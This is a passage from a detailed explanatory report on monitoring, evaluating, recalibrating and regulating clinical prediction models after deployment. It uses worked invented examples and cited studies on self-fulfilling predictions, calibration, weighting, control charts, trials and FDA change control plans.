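The pair is self-fulfilling if the AUC under this policy is at least as high as it was under the old one. The pair is harmful to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under this policy than under the old one. A model that changes nothing also counts as self-fulfilling, so self-fulfillment is worrying only when the pair is also harmful.

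The main result assumes that the treatment, the outcome and the single input each take two values. It also assumes that the old policy treated everyone or no one, that the new policy treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Under these conditions, a substantial set of models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. This is true however well they ranked patients before deployment, so good external validation gives no protection.

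They also prove that if the policy treats patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment never makes that outcome less likely, the AUC cannot fall. Monitoring the AUC therefore cannot detect the harm of withdrawing a useful treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. This harm occurs whenever fast-growing tumours respond to the treatment, even if they respond no better than slow-growing ones. When a policy instead treats patients at high risk of a bad outcome, as most alerts do, a model can be self-fulfilling only if the treatment harms at least some of them. This is less common, since regulators usually approve treatments that trials have shown to help on average.

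So the danger is greatest where doctors use a prognosis to decide whether to withhold treatment. The paper gives the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer as a real example, since it is intended partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

Within this simple setting, three facts are enough to tell whether deployment helped:

| Outcome predicted, and who gets treatment | Treated before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
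|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, such as a heart attack; high-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Harm; high-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Survival; likely survivors | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Survival; likely survivors | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The first row of the table shows the useful model that looked broken, and the last row shows the radiotherapy model. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models even when they included only treatments that help on average, and even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

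They suggest that a beneficial effect of this kind could help explain the low accuracy of Epic's first sepsis model in the 2021 Michigan test. The effect would have to be very large. For example, if the model's true sensitivity had been 60%, treatment would have had to prevent two thirds of the sepsis cases it flagged to lower the sensitivity to the 33% the researchers measured.

### Beyond two groups and a uniform past policy

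Before they had a model, hospitals usually treated some patients and not others, and most models give many different scores. The paper leaves these cases to future work, but small examples show which parts of the result still hold.

In an invented example, doctors at a hospital used to treat half of the patients with a good prognosis and half of those with a poor one. Survival was 70% in the good-prognosis group and 50% in the poor-prognosis group. The hospital then treats only the good-prognosis group. The effect on overall survival depends on how much each group gains from treatment.

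| | Survival (good / poor prognosis) | AUC | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% / 50% | 0.60 | 60% |
| After, if treatment adds 20 points for good and 10 for poor | 80% / 45% | 0.69 | 62.5% |
| After, if treatment adds 10 points for good and 20 for poor | 75% / 40% | 0.68 | 57.5% |

The AUC rises by almost the same amount whether the policy reduces or increases deaths. Self-fulfilling harm can still happen when the past policy was mixed, but the direction in which the AUC changes can no longer be used to detect it.

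The table of verdicts can be wrong when a model gives more than two scores, even if everyone used to receive treatment. In another invented example, a model predicts 40% survival for 100 patients, 50% for another 100 and 70% for a final 20. The hospital then withdraws treatment from everyone except the 20. Survival stays at 40% in the first group, which the treatment had not helped, but falls to 20% in the second, which had benefited greatly. Average survival drops from 47% to 34%. The AUC also drops, from 0.58 to 0.48, because the model ranks the second group above the first, which now has better survival. According to the last row of the table, this drop in AUC means that the deployment was beneficial, even though it lowered survival.

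The general warning is more reliable than the specific rules. A hospital can infer little about patients' welfare from a rise or fall in AUC after deployment unless it also knows how treatment changed and whom the treatment helps.

### Calibration before and after deployment

In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would have shown a discrepancy, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and 30% survived. The model in the alert example would also fail this check, with a predicted risk of 40% and an observed rate of 20%. Calibration checks can therefore reveal that outcomes have changed, although a new illness would also make outcomes differ from predictions.

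Van Amsterdam and colleagues turn this round. They prove that a model that was calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if it made no difference to the outcome. Write μ₀(x) and μ_f(x) for the outcome rate in group x before and after deployment, π₀ and π_f for the two policies, and Y₁ and Y₀ for a patient's outcome with and without treatment. Then

$$\mu_f(x) - \mu_0(x) = \big[\pi_f(x) - \pi_0(x)\big] \times \big[P(Y_1 = 1 \mid x) - P(Y_0 = 1 \mid x)\big]$$

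If the predictions match the outcomes both times, the left-hand side is zero, so one of the brackets must be zero. This means that either the group's treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on that group. The paper concludes that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions.

Much of this also applies to more than two groups. If the mix of patients is unchanged, so is the average predicted risk, and a calibrated model's average prediction equals the average outcome. The average outcome must therefore be the same before and after, however many inputs the model has and whatever doctors did in the past. Individual patients may still gain or lose. Suppose 200 patients have a predicted risk of 40%, and a new treatment lowers the true risk to 30% for half of them and raises it to 50% for the rest. The model remains calibrated at that score even though 100 patients are worse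 off.

The phrase "not useful" is also too strong. If the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy only from patients with slow-growing tumours, who gain nothing from it, survival would have stayed at 70% and 50% and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. Half the patients would have avoided the side effects, as the centre intended. A model can also free up beds or staff without changing the outcome it predicts. Moreover, the theorem applies only to outcomes that treatment can change. A mammography system predicts whether a woman has cancer now, and operating earlier does not change whether she has it.

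Still, the theorem is useful for checking claims of success. If a hospital says an alert has sharply reduced deaths, but predicted and observed death rates agree as closely as they did before the hospital introduced it, either the claim is wrong or the patients have changed too.

### Estimating outcomes without treatment

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues use potential outcomes to separate a model's accuracy from the effect of treatment. Y(1) is what would happen to a patient with the follow-up appointment, and Y(0) is what would happen without it. The hospital sees only one of these for each patient. The PPV without treatment is the share of flagged patients, including those who had an appointment, for whom Y(0) is a readmission. In the alert example, this is still 40% after the alerts go live.

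Doctors choose which flagged patients to treat, and the untreated ones tend to be healthier. Using only the untreated patients to estimate the risk that all flagged patients would face without treatment therefore tends to give too low a figure. Inverse propensity weighting corrects for this by counting each untreated patient as 1/p patients, where p is the probability that a similar patient goes untreated.

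| | Risk without treatment | Share treated | Untreated patients | Outcomes among them | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicker (500) | 60% | 90% | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Less sick (500) | 20% | 50% | 250 | 50 | 2 |

The untreated patients have 80 outcomes among 300, an apparent PPV of 27%. Weighting gives 30 × 10 + 50 × 2 = 400 outcomes among 1,000, which is the correct PPV of 40%.

Weighting works only under two assumptions. One is conditional exchangeability, which means that among patients with similar records, treatment must be unrelated to what would happen to them untreated. A doctor who treats a patient because of grey skin that isn't in the record breaks this assumption. If doctors pick out the worst of the sicker group in this way, so that the 50 left untreated have a risk of 40%, the weighted estimate drops to 30% and the model again looks worse than it is. The hospital cannot check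 the assumption from its own data, because it has no record of what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

The other assumption, positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. It fails when staff follow the model's advice closely. If doctors treat 99% of the sicker patients, only five remain untreated, and each has a weight of 100. One more bad outcome among those five would raise the estimated PPV by ten percentage points. If doctors treat all the sicker patients, there is nobody left to weight, and no calculation can show whether their risk without treatment was 60% or 10%. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that positivity is more likely to fail the more accurate the model is.

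Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that a hospital can sometimes avoid estimating these probabilities by monitoring only untreated patients and comparing outcomes at each level of predicted risk, instead of tracking an overall figure such as the AUC. This is valid under conditional exchangeability, or under the weaker condition that the selection bias stays constant. Suppose that 40% of all patients with a certain score would have the outcome if untreated, but only 30% of those whom doctors leave untreated have it. If this ten-point gap stays constant, a fall from 30% to 20% among the untreated patients means that the rate for all patients without treatment would have fallen from 40% to 30%.

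The gap may well change, for instance if doctors begin to distrust the model and rely more on their own impressions. In simulations, the chance of detecting a decline fell by 30% when such a change coincided with it. The simulations also varied how far clinicians trusted the model. At the highest level of trust, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and hardly anyone below it. Greater trust made little difference when risks had changed at both ends of the scale, but it substantially delayed the alarm when they had changed most among high-risk patients, because treatment had removed those patients from the monitored group.

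### Control charts and three monitoring criteria

Both teams use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) control chart, a method that factories have used since the 1950s to notice when a process goes wrong. For PPV, the hospital sets a minimum acceptable value, c. Each flagged patient then contributes c minus 1 if the outcome occurs and c if it does not, and the chart plots

$$C(t) = \max_{\tau \le t} \sum_{i=\tau}^{t} (c - y_i)$$

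where $y_i$ is 1 if flagged patient i had the outcome and 0 otherwise. The maximum covers every possible starting point τ, because nobody knows when a decline began. If c is 38% and the true PPV is 38%, the contributions cancel out over time. If the PPV falls to 28%, the sum rises by about 10 for every 100 flagged patients, and the alarm sounds when it crosses a control limit. The limit takes repeated looks into account, so the risk of a false alarm applies to the whole monitoring period and not to each check.

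A naive chart uses outcomes as recorded. In the alert example, treatment lowers the observed PPV to 20%, so the chart's sum would climb by 18 per 100 flagged patients and soon trigger an alarm even though the model was working. The corrected chart divides each observed outcome by the patient's probability of receiving the care in question.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues compare three criteria that such a chart could monitor:

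1. The average PPV and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome) stay above set limits.
2. Both values stay above set limits in each of several subgroups chosen beforehand.
3. The predicted risks are not over-confident in any subgroup. A risk above 50% must not exceed the true risk by more than a small tolerance, and one below 50% must not fall short of it by more than that.

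A hospital can apply each criterion to ordinary records, where clinicians choose the treatment, or to data in which it randomises the treatment with known probabilities. With ordinary records, the first two criteria require a preliminary study of how clinicians respond to the model after it goes live. Monitoring for over-confidence does not require this study, and it can control false alarms without positivity because it uses no inverse weights. However, it has little power to detect a problem with a treatment that almost no patients receive.

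The team tested all three on a simulated readmission model. The relation between patients' characteristics and readmission changed at patient 500, and the team set the control limits to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. They ran twelve versions, in which risks changed by 10 or 20 percentage points, with or without the follow-up appointment. The change affected all patients, a subgroup on the monitoring list, or a subgroup that the list did not match.

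The naive chart performed inconsistently. It was the fastest method when the change affected everyone, partly because the observed PPV had dropped as soon as the model went live, so the chart was already closer to raising an alarm when the change came. In other versions it was among the slowest. Of the methods that corrected for treatment, monitoring over-confidence was consistently the most powerful, and its advantage tended to be larger when the change was small or affected fewer patients. Neither average nor subgroup predictive values were reliably second best.

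Its advantage may be greater than the simulation suggests, because the researchers set the control limits in a way that made the other two criteria more sensitive than usual, and assumed that their estimates of the treatment probabilities had no error. But the simulation also favored all the corrected methods, because nothing outside the record influenced both treatment and readmission. On a real ward, a nurse's unrecorded worry could be related to both, which would bias the results of any corrected method that uses ordinary records.

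An alarm about over-confidence is also harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model's performance has declined or that its risk estimates were wrong for some subgroup from the start. This partly helps a hospital looking for long-standing shortcuts, but the affected subgroup still has to overlap with one on the list.

Randomising treatment sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it down when the change affected those without one, who were more numerous under ordinary care. The simulated randomisation was mild. For a patient whose predicted risk was 40 points lower with an appointment, it reduced the chance of getting one from 92% under ordinary care to 69%. Even so, it made inverse weights less extreme and the results of criteria that use them more stable.

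### Predictions that allow for their own effects

Another approach is to have the model account for the effect of its own predictions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) tests a model that receives the prediction it would make as an additional input and then predicts the final outcome. In simulations based on a breast-cancer dataset, this sometimes greatly improved accuracy. But accuracy is the wrong goal here. A radiotherapy model that accounted for doctors withdrawing treatment in response to its forecast could correctly predict 30% survival instead of 50%, and the patients would be no better off. *Actions Have Consequences* warns against treating the method as a sufficient solution.

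A model that gives a patient's risk both with and without treatment is more helpful to a doctor than a model that gives a single risk. A prediction of 40% without treatment and 20% with it would remain correct after the alerts went live, and would also show who stands to benefit. Developing such a model requires either trial data or the same assumptions as weighting.

### Randomising who sees the predictions

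A silent trial, in which clinicians don't see the model's scores, provides a baseline for monitoring. *Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary from an international consortium called CANAIRI, describes such trials as under-used. Since nobody acts on the scores, the model cannot alter the outcomes, and the hospital can measure the model's PPV under usual care. Once the alerts go live, this baseline gradually becomes outdated. A later fall in PPV may come from successful treatment or from new kinds of patient. Comparing outcomes before and after the alerts go live is similarly ambiguous, because other policies change too.

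Randomisation solves this by keeping part of the silent trial going. In the invented alert example, the hospital could withhold 100 of the 1,000 alerts at random. About 40 of those 100 patients would have the outcome, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 50%, which would rule out a true PPV of 20%. The difference between this 40% rate and the 20% rate among the 900 patients whose alerts were sent measures the benefit of the alert. However, about 20 of the 100 patients would have an outcome that treatment would have prevented. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues mention randomising patients to receive no recommendation from the model, but only where it is ethical. Randomisation is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the alert helps.

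When alerts are withheld for individual patients, clinicians may still treat those patients differently because they have seen the model's advice about others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore regard a cluster-randomised trial as the best test. It gives only some caregivers access to the model, then compares outcomes between the two groups' patients. For the radiotherapy model, such a trial would show 50% survival with the model and 60% without, even though the model's AUC would be rising. If individual patients could be randomised, about 385 in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting this difference in survival.

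Most alerts would need far larger trials. In the alert example, the outcome rate among all 10,000 patients falls from 5.8% to 3.8%, and a trial would need about 1,800 patients in each arm to detect that difference. A trial that randomises whole wards needs more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. With 200 patients per ward and a typical correlation of 0.01 between them, the number triples to about 5,300, or 27 wards in each arm. These figures assume that staff treat every flagged patient and that the treatment halves the risk. If the benefit were a quarter as large, the trial would need more than 30,000 patients in each arm, even if it randomised patients individually.

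Such trials are still scarce. The Health IT Answers blog post *Translational AI* gives a rough personal estimate of around 100 randomised trials of AI in healthcare, against thousands of papers about models, and notes that some of the trials had no positive result or were open to bias. The American Heart Association's *How should we think about monitoring the effect of AI-based tools* accepts that many evaluations will have to rely on observational data, but argues that some circumstances, particularly higher-risk ones, call for randomisation.

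A trial of the treatment, rather than the model, can also help. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) points out that when a trial randomly assigns follow-up phone calls, for example, the control group shows how well a model predicts readmission without them. Simply adding the patients who received calls would bias the result, so the paper proposes reweighting them to resemble patients who would or would not have been readmitted without a call. This allows the evaluation to use data from the whole trial.

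Developers often update a model before its trial is over, as happened with the mammography system in the MASAI trial. *Just Trial Once* (2025) examines what a finished trial can show about a later version. It starts from a trial in which one arm received the model's alerts and the other received none. It assumes that an alert from a more accurate model leads to outcomes at least as good as one from a less accurate model, and that the absence of an alert has the same effect whichever model is running. Patients whom the new version would not flag can then be compared with the arm that had no alerts. For patients whom both versions flag, the benefit is at least that of the old alerts, provided the new version is at least as accurate. But if the new version flags an additional 5% of all patients, no one like them received an alert in the trial. Their outcomes could be anything from all good to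 all bad, so the estimate of the overall outcome rate spans five percentage points. That range is wider than the benefit in the alert example, where the outcome rate fell by two points.

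## What recalibration and retraining can and cannot repair

When a model's predicted risks no longer match what happens to patients, its owner can update it. Updates range from changing a single number to training a new model. The smaller updates do not change how the model uses its inputs, so any shortcut it learned remains.

### Four kinds of update

Recalibration applies one formula to every predicted risk p to get a new risk p′:

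$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\,\text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Changing only the intercept, a, while keeping the slope, b, at 1 raises or lowers everyone's predicted risk. This suits a hospital where the only difference from the training data is how common the outcome is. Changing the slope as well spreads the predicted risks out or pulls them together. A fitted slope below 1 means that the original predictions were too extreme. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* (2026) describes a thyroid cancer model whose AUC approached 0.90 in patients from another centre. However, its slope there was 0.304, and the number of patients who had the outcome was only 61% of the number predicted.

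If b is above zero, a patient with a higher p always has a higher p′, so recalibration changes neither the ranking of patients nor the AUC. At a fixed alert threshold, recalibration changes which patients the model flags, but only as moving the threshold would.

Refitting estimates a new weight for each input. Retraining repeats the whole training process, perhaps with new inputs or a different kind of model. Both can change how the model ranks patients. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows the difference in a model that predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a birth, where a positive weight raises the predicted chance.

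| Input | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second treatment cycle, not first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| Sperm injected into the egg | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Changing the slope multiplied every weight by about 0.75, so it could not correct weights individually. Refitting reduced the weight for sperm injection almost to zero and changed the sign of the weight for male infertility. If either input were a shortcut that had stopped working, recalibration would have kept about three quarters of its effect.

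Refitting does not guarantee correct weights either. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* updated a model of complications after lung surgery with two kinds of recalibration and with refitting. The AUC was 0.694 originally, 0.695 after either recalibration and 0.703 after refitting, with a confidence interval from 0.644 to 0.762. Opening the chest raised the predicted odds of a complication by 64% in the original model but lowered them by 60% in the refitted one. All three updated versions passed the same calibration test, so the test could not show which weight was right.

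Refitting or retraining removes a shortcut only if the association does not hold in the new data. A network that uses chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs will learn to do so again if the new X-rays come from wards where most patients with collapsed lungs already have tubes.

### When one group has the wrong risk

In a hypothetical example, a shortcut causes a model to predict a 5% risk for the 10% of patients whose true risk is 20%. The model correctly predicts a 10% risk for everyone else. The average predicted risk is 9.5%, but 11% of patients have the outcome. Raising the model's intercept by about 0.16 closes this gap.

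| | True risk | Original prediction | After the intercept change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected by the shortcut (10%) | 20% | 5% | 5.8% |
| Everyone else (90%) | 10% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Average | 11% | 9.5% | 11% |

The average predicted risk is now correct, but the model still predicts less than a third of the true risk for patients affected by the shortcut. It also overstates the risk for the 90% of patients whose risk it used to predict correctly.

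Recalibration can also fit a slope. The best-fitting slope here is about −1.1, which reverses the ranking and gives both groups the correct risk. This works only because no unaffected patient has a score of 5%. Suppose instead that, in a group of 1,000 patients, 300 of the 900 unaffected patients have a true risk of 5%, and the model correctly gives them that score. Now 400 patients share the score, and 35 of them have the outcome. A formula that uses only the score must give all 400 the same risk, and the best single value is 8.75%. A calibration plot then looks perfect, although the predicted risk is far too low for the 100 affected patients and too high for the other 300.

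Subgroup recalibration adds a term for the affected patients:

$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b\,\text{logit}(p) + c\,g$$

Here g is 1 for a patient in the subgroup and 0 for anyone else. Setting c to 1.56, and leaving a at 0 and b at 1, raises the predicted risk for patients in the subgroup from 5% to 20% and leaves other patients' predictions unchanged. This can improve the AUC, because it changes how patients in the subgroup rank against everyone else. However, it only works if someone has found the subgroup and the record shows who belongs to it. The correction also doesn't change the ranking within the subgroup. A model that detects chest tubes could assign a higher risk to all patients without tubes, but it still couldn't identify which of them have a collapsed lung.

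Recalibrating a model on all patients together can also make predictions worse for a group whose predictions were accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone. Better care then lowers the true risk to 8% for men, who make up 90% of patients, while the risk for women stays at 10%. Adjusting the intercept lowers every prediction to 8.2%, which is too low for women.

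Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for such effects in 1.74 million operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. They trained models on operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days, then followed them for ten years. Whenever software detected that calibration was worsening across the whole population, it either kept the model or recalibrated it. It recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

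The researchers compared accuracy between women and men and between Black and White patients. Recalibration widened some gaps that had been stable, narrowed others and left others unchanged. When the gaps had been changing, it restored the earlier balance in some cases and worsened the imbalance in others. Women had only 9% of the operations, so estimates for them were imprecise, and the researchers call the study exploratory. Even so, the results give hospitals good reason to check each important subgroup after an update, including those whose predictions were sound before it.

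### Calibration drift

Recalibration works best when a model still ranks patients well but the outcome has become more or less common. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) tested seven models, all built on VA admissions from 2003, over the following nine years. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the AUC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All the models overestimated the risk, and the error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, found the same broad pattern of stable ranking and worsening calibration in models that predict death within 30 days of admission.

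A larger example is EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports EuroSCORE's performance in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Average predicted risk | Observed death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

By the end, the model predicted nearly three deaths for each one that occurred. A surgeon using it to advise a patient would have greatly overstated the risk of death, and a hospital comparing its deaths with the predicted number would have looked excellent even if it was no better than its neighbours.

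*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) found that calibration had shifted in some models for delirium and sepsis without affecting their clinical usefulness. An error in calibration changes a decision only if it moves a patient's predicted risk across the threshold for action.

Some apparent drift calls for repairing the model's inputs rather than recalibrating or retraining it. The Mayo Clinic runs a model called Control Tower that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. Faust, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, describe how the monitoring team noticed a gradual fall in the number of tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model did not recognise.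 The team linked the new code to the old input. Recalibration might have corrected the average risk, but the model would still have lacked the troponin results.

*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes a similarly misleading drop in performance at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the first year of a model that predicts suicidal behaviour, about one in 19 flagged patients had the outcome. In February 2021, only one in 136 did. The hospital had begun using the model on a much broader group of patients, and among the original group the figure was still one in 22. The model's accuracy had hardly changed for the original group, so the hospital needed to review its decision to extend the model to other patients.

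### Learning from treated patients

Updating can do harm when a model's own alerts have changed the outcomes. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a 40% risk, and treatment prompted by an alert halves it. If the hospital refits the model to these outcomes, it will predict a 20% risk for such patients, which is below the alert threshold of 30%, and stop flagging them. Staff then stop giving the treatment, the risk returns to 40%, and the number of patients with the outcome rises from 380 to 580.

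The next refit restores the 40% prediction, and the cycle starts again. Each version fits the data it was trained on but is wrong for the period in which the hospital uses it. Recalibrating the intercept and slope would have the same effect, since it also matches predictions to observed rates. Refitting every year on all the data collected so far doesn't solve the problem, because the pooled rate settles near the 30% threshold and patients get the alerts in only about half of the years.

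A hospital may not be able to tell from its outcomes that it is in this position. Vanderbilt also uses LACE+, a readmission model that the hospital had calibrated to its own patients. For two and a half years, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions showed no clear trend, but in the following year it may have begun to fall. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that this could mean the hospital had become better at preventing readmissions or the model had become less accurate. Recalibration would bring the predictions back in line with outcomes in both cases, but if the hospital had improved, it would also erase the evidence of the improvement.

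The loop can also run the other way, when a false alarm makes itself come true. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with the records of 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They assumed that if the model wrongly predicted a death and the doctor trusted it, the patient received palliative care instead of treatment and died. The simulation went through the same steps for each batch of patients:

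1. The model predicts who will die.
2. Some or all of its false alarms become recorded deaths, depending on how far doctors trust it.
3. The model learns from these altered records.
4. The researchers choose a new threshold that should keep the false-positive rate at its original level, then measure the actual rate on patients whose records they have not altered.

In one experiment, a logistic regression model started with a false-positive rate of 20%. Over 50 updates, the rate kept rising while the AUC stayed about the same. The updates had raised everyone's predicted risk without much changing how patients ranked relative to one another, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the increase in false positives.

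Without the feedback, updating a model every year worked much better than never updating it, but with the feedback it worked worse. The false-positive rate rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model less and when each update also used the original training data. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst methods, although an earlier study had recommended it for adapting to a change in a hospital's record system. The choice of data therefore depends on whether the model has influenced recent outcomes.

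Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect patients from the update data. Leaving out everyone the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the false deaths, which a real hospital could not identify. In the treatment example, leaving out flagged patients would also stop successful alerts from lowering the predicted risk. However, the model then learns nothing new about the patients at highest risk. The researchers describe their simulation as a worst case. It shows that retraining can amplify errors, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

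### How often to update, and with how much data

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites QRISK as a model whose developers update it on a schedule, once a year. The 2017 kidney-injury study instead recommends updating in response to periods of rapid drift, and the software in the VA surgery study did this. In the VA study, two of the six recalibrations of the readmission model came in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

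Updating a model can worsen its calibration even when nothing has changed, because each new estimate contains random error. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* simulated a constant outcome rate and found that every updating method produced worse calibration than not updating. When the outcome rate changed steadily, the calibration of the model that was never updated worsened at each step.

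The random error in a new intercept has a standard error of roughly

$$SE(a) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,r\,(1-r)}}$$

where n is the number of patients and r is the outcome rate. In the worked example, with a rate of 11%, it would take about 1,500 patients before the 95% confidence interval for a shift of 0.16 would typically exclude zero. Larger updates estimate more numbers and need more data.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) measured the effect of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. The model was built on transplants from 2007 to 2009, then updated every quarter with data from 10,948 people who had transplants in the United States between 2010 and 2015. Each update used about 456 patients, of whom about 60 had died.

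| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated each time | AUC | Calibration slope (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.758 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.771 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.570 | 0.021 |

Refitting 15 parameters to 60 deaths produced a model whose predictions had almost no relation to the size of the real risk. When each quarterly refit used the latest eight quarters of patients, the AUC recovered to 0.602 and the slope to 0.761. Recalibration worked about equally well with one quarter of data or eight. It can't change how patients are ranked within a quarter, but the AUC still changed slightly because the researchers corrected each quarter differently and then pooled them all to calculate it.

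These results somewhat overstate how fast a hospital could react. Schnellinger and colleagues tested each update on the next quarter's patients, but counting deaths within a year of a transplant takes a year, so a real update would have reached patients at least three quarters later.

Using more data also means using older data, which may no longer describe current patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* dealt with this in a covid-19 model by using only the latest 2,000 patients. A small hospital might need years to see that many. Davis, Walsh and Matheny suggest that such hospitals could monitor and update models together through the networks they already use to exchange records.

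### Small losses that add up

A hospital might accept an update if its AUC is no more than 0.01 below that of the version it replaces. A model that starts at 0.85 and loses 0.01 with each update would then fall to 0.75 after ten updates, all of which passed. Statisticians call this biocreep, a term from drug trials that test whether each new drug is at most slightly worse than the last.

Comparing every new version with the original on the same recent patients prevents this if the original still performs well. If the original's AUC has fallen to 0.70, an update with an AUC of 0.71 could pass. So a hospital also needs a fixed minimum standard of performance, and it helps to compare each update with the best earlier version too.

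Repeated testing makes it more likely that a harmful update will pass, just as checking many subgroups makes a false finding more likely. If 20 harmful updates each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same test patients increases the risk, since developers may choose versions that happen to perform well on those patients. Feng and colleagues discuss online hypothesis testing, which controls the error rate across a series of proposed updates. It offers some of the strongest guarantees available, but they hold only if the new data represent the patients on whom doctors will use the model.

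A stable overall AUC can also hide worse performance for a small group of patients. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) warn in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* about catastrophic forgetting, in which a model that learns from new data gets worse at cases it used to handle. These may be rare diseases or small patient groups that barely appear in the latest data. Developers can reduce the risk by mixing old cases into the new training data or by freezing parts of the network. They also need to keep a separate set of rare cases and test every version of the model on it.

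### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical prediction models as medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, when the FDA required approved algorithms to stay locked, Feng and colleagues explained that this prevented harmful updates but also let models' performance decay. The FDA had proposed in 2019 that manufacturers describe in advance how they would generate and test changes.

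In December 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without applying again. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the new version. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

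A plan for a hypothetical sepsis alert might allow the manufacturer to recalibrate the model once a year, using data from at least 5,000 recent patients at ten hospitals. On patients not used for the update, the new version would have to reach a sensitivity of at least 70% overall and 65% in each of six listed subgroups. If it did, the manufacturer would tell hospitals what had changed and release it; otherwise, the manufacturer would keep the old version. Using the alert on children would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

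Fixed minimums like these limit cumulative decline, which a rule comparing each version only with the previous one would allow. But an updated model can still pass the plan's tests while relying on a shortcut that all ten hospitals share. If the tests use outcomes that the model's alerts have changed, a useful version can fail, and a version that has learned not to flag treatable patients can pass. A better plan would reserve a test group of patients whose outcomes the alerts had not influenced, or state how the manufacturer will correct for the effects of treatment.

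The plan also gives permission only to the manufacturer. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that licences for commercial models may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and that hospitals may lack the documentation to do either well. If a hospital finds that a model it bought underestimates risk in one group of its patients, it may have to wait for the manufacturer or switch the model off, even if it knows the exact correction.

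## Audits, incident reports and the authority to withdraw a model

Before a hospital switches a model off, it needs to know why the numbers on its dashboard have changed. A fall in positive predictive value (PPV) can come from a broken model, a successful treatment or a new kind of patient. An audit, which is an investigation of a model's data, behaviour and errors, can distinguish these causes. It takes longer than routine monitoring, but the auditor can look at individual patients and follow up anything unusual.

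### How an audit proceeds

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts a general AI auditing procedure for use in medicine. The adapted procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The paper's running example is an audit of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays.

In the scoping stage, the auditors write down what the model is for, what benefit the hospital expects from it and which failures would be unacceptable. When the hip model detects a fracture, the patient is meant to go straight to the orthopaedic team, so a missed fracture can delay surgery and a false alarm can lead to a needless admission.

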